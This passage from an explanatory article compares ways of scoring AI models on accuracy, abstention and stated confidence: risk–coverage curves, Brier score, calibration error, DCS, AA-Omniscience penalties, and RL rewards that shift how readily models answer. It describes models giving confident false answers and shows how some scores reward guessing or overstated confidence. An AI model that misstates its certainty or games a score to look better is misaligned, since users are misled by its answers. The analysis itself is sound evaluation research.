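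IBM faced the same problem when it built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show that penalises wrong answers. Watson calculated its confidence in its best answer and pressed the buzzer only if that confidence was high enough. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) measured progress by plotting precision against the percentage of questions answered, which is the risk–coverage curve turned upside down.

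The plot compares two theoretical systems that both have an accuracy of 40%. One has perfect confidence estimates. Out of 100 questions, the 50 it is most confident about include all 40 that it gets right, so answering only those 50 gives a precision of 80%. The other system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its precision stays at 40% however few questions it answers. Better confidence estimates can thus double precision at half coverage without adding to the system's knowledge.

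IBM also used the plot to set a target. Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically got to answer 40% to 50% of the questions, with a precision of 85% to 95%. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, got to answer 62% on average, with a precision of 92%. IBM's earlier question-answering system had a precision of 47% on the 5% of clues it was most confident about and 13% on all of them. Its confidence was somewhat informative, but even its most confident answers were far less precise than a human champion's.

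Human players appear on the plot as single dots, one per game, because nobody knows how they would have done on the questions they left to others. Most published chatbot results have the same limitation. The rerun by Kalai and colleagues gives two dots for GPT-5-mini, which answered 36.8% of SimpleQA with a precision of 43% by default, and 98.5% with a precision of 22% when told to guess. Both of o4-mini's dots are close to full coverage. On the 36.8% of questions o4-mini was most confident about, its precision could have been anything from 0 to 55%, so a full curve might have shown either model to be more precise at that coverage.

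### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

A user rarely needs the whole curve. She may only want to know how many questions a system can answer without its errors exceeding a limit she has chosen. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv published a method for image-recognition networks that starts from this limit. The user names the highest error rate she will accept, and the method finds a confidence threshold that keeps to it with high probability. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% while still classifying almost 60% of the images. (An image counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.)

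In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a model on a mix of questions like and unlike its training data, and measured what share of them it could answer while staying 80% accurate. It could answer 48% when they ranked answers by the model's own probabilities, and 56% when they ranked them using a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

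In the five-question example, coverage at 80% accuracy is 60% for the first model, 40% for the second and 0% for the third. These figures are easier to explain to a customer than an area of 0.13 or 0.20. But each describes only one point on the curve, so a system tuned for 80% accuracy may do poorly for someone who needs 99%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept such figures for a particular application but want developers to compare methods across all thresholds.

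### Flaws in the area measure

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how many answers are right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right answers (C) and two wrong ones (W) make six such pairs. Listed from most to least confident, the order C, C, C, W, W has the right answer first in all six pairs and scores 1. The order C, C, W, C, W has it first in five pairs and scores 0.83, and W, W, C, C, C has it first in none and scores 0. Random confidence scores 0.5 on average.

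A model's knowledge does not affect its AUROC. A model with one right answer in a hundred scores a perfect 1 if it is most confident about that answer. AURC responds to both knowledge and ranking, and is the most common measure in the field. But Traub and colleagues object that it gives far too much weight to confident errors, as Voorhees's results already suggested. As a result, AURC can get worse when the ranking gets better. The next table shows this for two more orders with an accuracy of 60%.

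| Order | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, C, C, C, W | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| C, W, W, C, C | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The first order puts more right answers above wrong ones, yet its AURC is worse because of the one error at the very top.

The last column shows the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which Traub and colleagues propose as a fix. At each step, AUGRC divides the number of wrong answers kept by the total number of questions, whereas AURC divides it by the number of answers kept. For W, C, C, C, W, the steps are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.24. In a test of 100 questions, the most confident error counts about seven times as much as one in the middle of the list under AURC, but only about twice as much under AUGRC.

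On a long test the new measure has a simple form. If a is accuracy and e = 1 − a, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × e + e²/2

Better ranking lowers the first term. If ranking quality stays the same, higher accuracy lowers the total, so the measure cannot get worse when a model improves in either ranking or accuracy and stays the same in the other.

The two areas reflect different concerns. A patient whose scan the system has already classified wants to know how likely that result is to be wrong, which is the selective risk. A hospital may want to know how often the next scan will produce an error that nobody catches, which is the generalised risk. Traub and colleagues consider only generalised risk suitable for averaging over thresholds. Their view is persuasive for comparing methods, but someone who will only use a system's top 5% of answers has good reason to care more about errors there,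 and a measure that gives those errors less weight would serve her badly.

Earlier attempts to fix AURC were less successful. Geifman and colleagues, who introduced AURC in 2018, also proposed subtracting the lowest area possible at a model's accuracy, to leave only the quality of the ranking. In the first table, this gives 0, 0.07 and 0.58. Later researchers found that the result still depended on accuracy. Another group rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the same weighting of errors and therefore the same fault. Traub and colleagues found that a version of the F-score for these curves falls as accuracy rises above about 56%.

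When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of calculating confidence on six data sets, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the methods on five of the data sets. They tested classifiers, not language models, so it is unclear how often the ranking would change in question answering.

### The Brier score

All the measures so far use only the order of the confidence figures. Suppose a model gives its three right answers 95%, 94% and 93%, and its two wrong ones 92% and 91%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1. But a user who discards everything below 90% will keep both errors, because the figures are far too high. She could exclude them by setting the threshold at 92.5% if she had test results, but most people will assume that an answer marked 92% has a 92% chance of being right.

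Proper scoring rules check the numbers directly. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a model states confidence c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

(c − y)²

and lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01.

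A model gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 50% gives 0.25, 90% gives 0.33 and 100% gives 0.40. For a true probability p and a reported confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term is fixed once the model has chosen its answer, and the second is zero only when c equals p.

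The model with confidence figures between 91% and 95% has a Brier score of 0.34. Giving 60% confidence for every answer would have improved the score to 0.24, even though the model would have lost its perfect ranking. Traub and colleagues object to mixing ranking and calibration in this way when the aim is to choose which answers to keep. The Brier score also requires a probability, so it cannot assess a confidence measure that only ranks answers.

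The Brier score has a more serious problem in question answering, because the model chooses its own answers. It can give an absurd answer to every question, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The evaluator therefore has to reward right answers as well as accurate confidence.

### Averaging over every threshold

The open rubric of Kalai and colleagues leads to a way of doing this. In its abstention-reward form, the scores are 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator takes one answer with stated confidence c and scores it at every threshold from 0 to 1, counting it as given when t is no higher than c and as withheld when t is above c. The average score has two parts:

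1. At thresholds from 0 to c, the model answers and scores y. These thresholds make up a share c of the total, so they contribute cy.
2. At thresholds from c to 1, the model abstains and scores t. The integral of t from c to 1 is (1 − c²)/2.

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the sum can be rearranged:

cy + (1 − c²)/2 = 1/2 + 1/2 × [y − (c − y)²]

Averaged over a whole test, this equals 1/2 + (accuracy − Brier score)/2. An evaluator who reports both has therefore already reported how the model would do, on average, across all thresholds applied to its stated confidence.

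The combined score removes the incentive to give absurd answers. A model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected score of 1/2 + p²/2, so its best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and report its true confidence in it. A wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0.5, the same as an abstention. At 100% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1.

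OpenAI published no confidence figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, but the formula still works with their counts. The first row of the table assigns 100% confidence to every answer and 0% to every abstention. The second row shows what each model would have scored if it had instead labelled all its answers with its actual precision, 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini.

| Average score over all thresholds | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
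|---|---|---|---|
| Answers count as 100% confident | 0.480 | 0.245 | 0.500 |
| Answers carry the model's precision | 0.550 | 0.529 | 0.500 |

The first row is half the net score plus one half, so confidence scoring reduces to net score when the model gives no confidence figures. In the second row, both models overtake the always-abstaining one, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.235 to 0.021. Most of o4-mini's deficit comes from presenting every answer as certain. Labelling all its answers 24% would warn a user that about three in four are wrong, but would not help her find the right ones.

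Averaging over thresholds still involves a choice of penalty, because it gives every threshold the same weight. Half the weight goes to thresholds below 50%, which correspond to penalties of less than one point, and only 5% goes to those above 95%, the range a hospital might care about. If the evaluator instead averages the error-penalty version of the rubric, a right answer given with confidence c scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses about 3.6 points, and one at 100% loses infinitely many. Both averages are proper scoring rules, so both encourage honest confidence figures, but they can rank two imperfect models differently.

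### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration error measures the mismatch, and Humanity's Last Exam is the most prominent test to publish it. Its paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes asking each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The usual calculation groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and combines the gaps as a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

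| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Their very large errors show that they gave wrong answers with high confidence on questions far too hard for them. The measure is useful because accuracy alone would not distinguish a model that reports low confidence on such questions from one that reports high confidence.

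Comparing calibration errors between models is harder, because accuracy affects them directly. If two models both report 90% confidence on every question, one with 3% accuracy has a calibration error of 87% and one with 22% accuracy has an error of 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error is 17 points lower than GPT-4o's and its accuracy is 19 points higher, so the whole improvement could have come from being right more often. GPT-5's calibration error improved by more than its higher accuracy alone would explain. The calibration error is a root mean square, which is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so GPT-5's average confidence was at most about 75%, which is still three times its accuracy.

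Calibration error does not measure how often a model states falsehoods, as two extreme cases from Kalai and colleagues show. A model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, although every answer is a hallucination. A model that answers every question correctly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

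In a less extreme case, a model that gets a quarter of the questions right can assign 25% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence would be useless for selective answering, because any threshold would keep all of the answers or none. The Brier score is better in this respect. It would be 0.19 for this model and a perfect 0 for a model with the same accuracy that assigned 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones, although both have a calibration error of 0.

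### The Distributional Correctness Score

Even a proper scoring rule, as used here, looks only at the confidence in the answer the model gives. Burns also counts the other options in the score introduced earlier as an alternative to thresholds. The full formula of this Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

DCS = (r × P_right − L × P_wrong) × (1 − P_IDK)

where P_right, P_wrong and P_IDK are the probabilities of the correct option, of all the incorrect ones together and of "I don't know". The weights r and L set the reward and the penalty, and both are 1 by default. The score then runs from −1, for complete confidence in wrong options, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Putting everything on "I don't know" gives 0.

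The appeal of DCS is clearest for lucky guesses. Suppose a model assigns 26% probability to the right option, 25%, 24% and 24% to three wrong ones, and 1% to "I don't know". It gets a full point for accuracy because the right option is narrowly the most probable, but its DCS is −0.47. A model that assigns 96% to the right option and 1% to each of the others also gets a full point for accuracy, but its DCS is 0.92.

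Burns tested six language models on 12 established multiple-choice benchmarks, adding an "I don't know" option to each. All six were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the largest had about 8 billion parameters. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below 0. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which its accuracy was 68%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Mistral 7B had a DCS of −0.34 but a simple net score of almost exactly 0. Its top choices were therefore right about as often as they were wrong, but it put much more probability on wrong options than on right ones.

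Burns takes the negative scores as a sign of widespread overconfidence, but part of the pattern comes from the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly and never uses "I don't know" gets 0 with two options, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten. The six benchmarks on which every model scored below 0 mostly offer four or more options, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, had the lowest average score across the six models. On COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which have two options, nearly all the scores were slightly above 0. Comparing models on the same benchmark is therefore more informative than checking whether a score is positive or negative.

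Burns chose not to make DCS a proper scoring rule. He argues that benchmark questions have fixed answers, unlike tomorrow's weather, so it makes no sense to reward a model for reporting how often each option is right. He thinks the score should instead reflect whether the model abstains rather than giving a confident wrong answer.

DCS can reward a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model thinks option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. If it reports those figures, its expected DCS is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it puts 100% on A, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The best strategy is to put 100% on the most likely option if its chance of being right is above 50%, and on "I don't know" if it is below. A model tuned to maximise DCS would therefore learn to make the same decision as under net score, and its probabilities would give users no further information.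 The argument from fixed answers doesn't solve this problem, because a model can be uncertain about a fixed fact, and its 60% answers can still be right 60% of the time over many questions.

DCS is more useful as a diagnostic for models that have not been trained on it. Two models each had an accuracy of exactly 0% on one two-option benchmark but a DCS slightly above 0. Most likely, "I don't know" was the most probable choice on every question, while the remaining probability tended to favour the right option. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these cases from total failure.

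### Users see an answer, not a curve

The main objection to confidence scoring is that a person who asks a chatbot a question gets one reply. She never sees how the model would respond at other thresholds, and a good curve doesn't help her if the model confidently tells her something false. Supporters can reply that someone else may apply the threshold for her, as IBM did with Watson. A company can hide any answer below a confidence level suited to its customers. For such a product, the curve is the most useful information an evaluator can provide, because it shows the tradeoff between accuracy and the share of questions answered at each threshold.

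Most assistants decide for themselves whether to answer, and those decisions may not follow their stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini. For a model like that, the curve shows how it would perform if a filter withheld its low-confidence answers, but no such filter is in use.

*I-CALM* compares the two approaches more directly. Its prompt asks for a confidence figure, states that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4, and adds principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Under those payoffs, a model should answer when it is more than 70% sure. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 56.4% of the questions in PopQA, a set about obscure facts, and got 35.5% of those wrong. When the researchers removed the payoffs and principles and instead kept the same share of answers by selecting those with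 the highest stated confidence, 32.3% were wrong.

The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, instead made fewer errors when they decided whether to answer under the *I-CALM* prompt than when their answers were ranked by confidence. So a confidence curve can overstate or understate how well a model will do when it makes the decision itself. Even for GPT-5-mini, the result depends on the measure. The *I-CALM* prompt improved its Brier score from 0.218 to 0.186, but the average over all thresholds works out at about 0.63 with the prompt and 0.62 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

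Showing the confidence figure to users would partly close the gap between the curve and the reply, because a user who sees "20% confident" can apply her own threshold. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard such warnings, and they think it is often better to withhold the answer. For a user who ignores the figure, a wrong answer given at 20% confidence does as much harm as one given at 100%, so a score that penalises the 20% answer less overstates how safe the model is for her. An error penalty on the reply itself measures her risk better.

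Assistants also express doubt in words far more often than in percentages. A user can infer something about confidence from a reply that begins "I would guess", but an evaluator cannot plot that confidence on a curve without first deciding what probability the phrase stands for. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt existing tests to handle such phrases.

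## Whether the choice of metric changes which model looks best

The choice of metric can change which model ranks first, even among the models people choose between in practice. Artificial Analysis publishes three scores for the same replies on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. A different model led on each score, both at the benchmark's launch in November 2025 and after its revision in October 2026.

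### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded ambiguous ones. The team tried the questions on models from many companies to keep the set difficult. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

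Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to be clear when they do not know an answer, because this is better than getting it wrong, but it does not specify how much better. It therefore falls between a closed and an open rubric, and a model has no way to work out whether to give an answer that it estimates has a 40% chance of being correct.

A second language model grades the replies, using SimpleQA's categories plus one for partial answers. For the coal question, "25" counts as partial because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. "28.0" counts as incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. If P is the number of partial answers, the total is N = C + W + P + A, and the hallucination rate becomes W/(W + P + A). Accuracy and net score are calculated as before, with net score on a scale from −100 to 100. At launch,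 Artificial Analysis called net score the Omniscience Index.

Any two of these three metrics determine the third. The share of questions a model got wrong is its accuracy minus its net score (as a percentage), or its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not get right. The counts of wrong answers below are calculated this way. The calculation doesn't separate partial answers from abstentions among the remaining replies, but both score zero under an error penalty.

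### The launch results

In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis reported that only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The company also reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
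|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |

Some of these reversals hold over a wider range of penalties than others. GPT-5 got three more questions right per hundred than Claude 4.1 Opus and about 18 more wrong, so any penalty above roughly 0.16 points per wrong answer puts Opus ahead. Claude 4.5 Haiku also beat GPT-5 on net score, with fewer than half as many right answers, but that result requires a penalty of at least 0.83 points. With a penalty of half a point, GPT-5 would rank higher.

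A model that abstained on everything would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but the most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. All four models in the table would then score above 0, from about 5 for Haiku to 20 for Claude 4.1 Opus, still narrowly ahead of Grok 4.

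The ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A law firm and a hospital using the same metric could therefore have good reason to pick different models.

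### GPT-5.5 in spring 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience and came first on the Intelligence Index. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* compares it with its two closest rivals. In the table, the rivals' accuracies and every model's share of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score | Hallucination rate |
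|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 26 | 36% |

Each metric puts a different model first. GPT-5.5 got about two more questions right per hundred than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but about 15 more wrong, so even a small penalty of about 0.12 points per wrong answer puts it behind. Claude Opus 4.7's lead on hallucination rate is less persuasive, because Gemini gave about ten more right answers and only three more wrong ones. Opus is the better choice only for someone who would deduct roughly four points or more per error.

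### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, and version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions.

Each metric on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page has a different leader: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on net score (54), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy (68%), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate (4%). Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and Fable 5.1 has 46. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon has an accuracy of 58%, ten points above Argon's, and a hallucination rate of 11%, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5.

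The next table re-scores these four models at several penalties. The counts are inferred from rounded rates, and the L = 1 column gives the published net scores.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 57 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 57 | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 56 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
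| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 47 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 gives about 10 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. They tie at a penalty of about 0.57 (between 0.5 and 0.6, allowing for rounding), equivalent to a confidence threshold of 36%. Carbon then leads until the penalty reaches about 4, a threshold of 80%, where Argon overtakes it. At the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version, Fable 5.1 would beat Carbon by about a point. The two are much closer than gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, where almost any penalty gave the same winner.

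Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers 20 more correctly than Argon and about 20 more incorrectly. At L = 1 these differences cancel out, so the models have the same net score, although few users would regard them as interchangeable.

With 3,000 questions, the standard error of a net score is roughly 1 to 1.5 points. Carbon's six-point lead is much larger than that, but the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance in which questions the test included.

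These results cover the leading models of late October 2026. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and one point ahead of Carbon.

### One set of replies, several hallucination rates

News reports often quote a hallucination rate without giving its denominator. The next table shows three versions of the rate, all calculated from the same replies. The middle column leaves out partial answers, and the first three models were tested on the original test.

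| Wrong answers as a share of | All questions | Questions attempted | Replies not fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5% | 7% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86%, but about 39% of its answers to questions chosen to be difficult were false. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch by Artificial Analysis's definition, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, a slightly higher share than for GPT-5. Its low rate came from abstaining on most of the questions it could not answer.

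Haiku and Fable 5.1 both answered 22% of all questions wrong, but Fable's published rate is more than twice as high. That rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, and Fable gets far more questions right, so its denominator is smaller. The comparison is only illustrative, since the two models took different versions of the test.

The same problem arises between tests. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Google's internal testing found Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without web search. Gemini 3 Pro got about the same share of SimpleQA questions wrong in tests by Kalai and colleagues, but its hallucination rate in those tests would be above 90% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

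Similar figures can also measure different things. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a hallucination rate of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without web search on HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The model's rate on the original AA-Omniscience was similar, at 58%, but HalluHard also counts a reply as a hallucination if it cites a real source that does not support the claim. The AA-Omniscience rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it answered about 33% of all questions wrongly.

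Net score and hallucination rate favour different models on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate, at 4% against Carbon's 11%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confuses the two metrics when it calls Carbon the frontier model least likely to hallucinate because it came first on the benchmark. The article also takes Carbon's net score of 54 as a sign that the best models are far from consistently reliable. That score reflects gaps in Carbon's knowledge more than false statements, since about 37 of the 46 points it lost came from abstentions and partial answers, and it was right on about 93% of the questions it answered.

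### When a better model gets a worse score

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose that in every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it had previously declined, and nothing else changed. It would still give 22 wrong answers, but the total of wrong answers and declined questions would fall from 32 to 31, so its hallucination rate would rise from 68.8% to 71.0%.

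This is reasonable if the rate is meant to describe what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Fable would now have fewer gaps in its knowledge and would guess in a larger share of them. It is a problem when the rate becomes part of a ranking, as it does in the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5%. If a is accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions, AA-Omniscience contributes

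10a + 5(1 − h)

points out of a possible 15. For Fable 5.1, the hypothetical improvement adds 0.10 points for accuracy and removes 0.11 for hallucination. The total falls from 8.36 to 8.35, and it falls for any values consistent with the published rounding.

A loss of 0.01 points will not influence any developer. The formula has a larger effect on how confident a model must be before another answer raises its expected score. Replacing an abstention with a right answer changes the total in proportion to 10 − 5h/(1 − a), because accuracy rises while the denominator of h shrinks. Replacing it with a wrong answer changes the total in proportion to −5/(1 − a). If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it pays when

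p × [10 − 5h/(1 − a)] > (1 − p) × 5/(1 − a)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − a)/5 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1/(3 − 2a − h)

| Model | Points out of 15 | Confidence needed for one more answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.3 | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.6 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0 | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.4 | Over 100% |

The threshold rises with both accuracy and the hallucination rate. Opus 5.5 would need to be 84% sure of an answer to benefit from giving it, and Fable 5.1 would not benefit even from an answer it was certain of. Under net score, the threshold is 50% for every model.

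A threshold above 100% is unusual under the current weights. It occurs only when the share of questions answered wrongly exceeds 2(1 − a)², where a is accuracy. Fable 5.1 answered 22% wrongly, just above its limit of 20.5%. Under the equal weights of version 4.0 of the index, the limit was (1 − a)². Results like GPT-5.5's, with 57% right and 37% wrong, would have far exceeded the limit of about 18% at that accuracy. Shifting weight towards accuracy has therefore reduced the problem.

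Artificial Analysis could remove it entirely by replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly. With weights of 10 and 5, this would give the same ranking as an error penalty of 0.5. Fable 5.1 would move from last of these four models to first, though its lead over Opus 5.5 would be small enough to be due to rounding.

The non-hallucination rate, which makes up 5% of the index, also decided which model ranked first in late October. Carbon scored 59 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. The non-hallucination rate contributed about 4.5 points to Carbon's score and 2.5 to Opus's. If Artificial Analysis had put the full 15% weight on accuracy, Carbon would have lost about 1.6 points and Opus would have gained about 0.8, enough to put Opus first whatever the unrounded totals were.

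### Which ranking serves users

Jackson and colleagues say that net score matches how useful a model is in practice, but they offer no data from users to support this. The choice between Fable 5.1 and Carbon depends on whether a wrong answer harms a user more than about 0.57 times as much as a right answer helps, which AA-Omniscience cannot measure.

The break-even point also applies to looking up answers after an abstention. Suppose a wrong answer is useless but otherwise harmless, and a user who reads "I don't know" looks the answer up elsewhere without any effort. If she finds it more than about 36% of the time, she ends up with more correct answers using Carbon, because with Fable she would accept 22 false answers per hundred questions and never look those up. If she checks every answer anyway, she will catch most of the false ones, and Fable's additional right answers become more valuable.

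To measure these quantities, researchers could randomly assign people in one occupation to different assistants for their own work, then count the right answers they ended up with and the errors left in their finished work, and record how long they spent checking. Using one model with two instructions, one cautious and one encouraging guesses, would be a cleaner comparison than Carbon against Fable, because the model's knowledge would be the same in both groups.

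The questions should come from the users too. Artificial Analysis selects difficult questions and removes those that have become too easy, so models lack the answer far more often on its test than they would in ordinary work. With web search, they would lack it even less often. Sims reports that Oumi, an AI company, found that Google's search summaries, when generated with Gemini 3, were accurate on 91% of SimpleQA questions. Google disputed the test, and Oumi relied on AI tools to grade it, but the result suggests that a model's error rate from memory is a poor guide to how often a product with search will be wrong.

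Access to search does not clearly favour either kind of model. Jackson and colleagues think that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may be well suited to using tools, because a model that recognises what it does not know can pass the question to a search engine. They also argue that a model needs knowledge to search well. The launch announcement from Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means "Model Context Protocol", and so searches for the wrong thing.

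User votes are easier to collect than outcomes but are weaker evidence here. On Arena.ai, where people choose between two anonymous replies, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for text in late April 2026. This ranking fits its high hallucination rate, but people also vote on style and helpfulness, and a voter who does not know the answer may well prefer a confident made-up answer to an abstention.

Artificial Analysis already varies the weights by type of work. Its methodology, *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, describes a finance index that gives 5% of the weight to avoiding invented figures and citations, and a strategy and operations index that gives 30% to business knowledge. Both components use AA-Omniscience. The company set the weights by its own judgement, and outcome data from each occupation could show whether they are right.

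## Whether training on a score changes when a model answers

A metric can change how readily a model answers in two ways. Developers may compare versions of a model by benchmark score and release the one that scores highest, which favours versions that guess. They may also use a score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The evidence that training rewards change how readily a model answers is much stronger, because researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them. The argument that benchmark rankings do so still rests mostly on the incentive described earlier, which *I-CALM* cites as motivation but does not test.

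### What each reward teaches

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This three-way reward is the net score applied to one question.

| Reward | Expected reward for answering | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
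|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| Three-way | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm in which the model writes several replies to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, so the model does not have to work out which replies score best.

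Suppose the model writes twelve replies, of which three are right, seven are wrong and two are abstentions. The binary reward averages 0.25, so before the division each right answer gets +0.75, and each error or abstention gets −0.25. Training therefore discourages abstaining as much as being wrong. The three-way reward averages −0.33, so right answers get +1.33, errors get −0.67 and abstentions get +0.33, and the model learns to abstain more often on this question. If seven answers were right and three wrong, abstentions would get −0.33 and become rarer.

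### TruthRL

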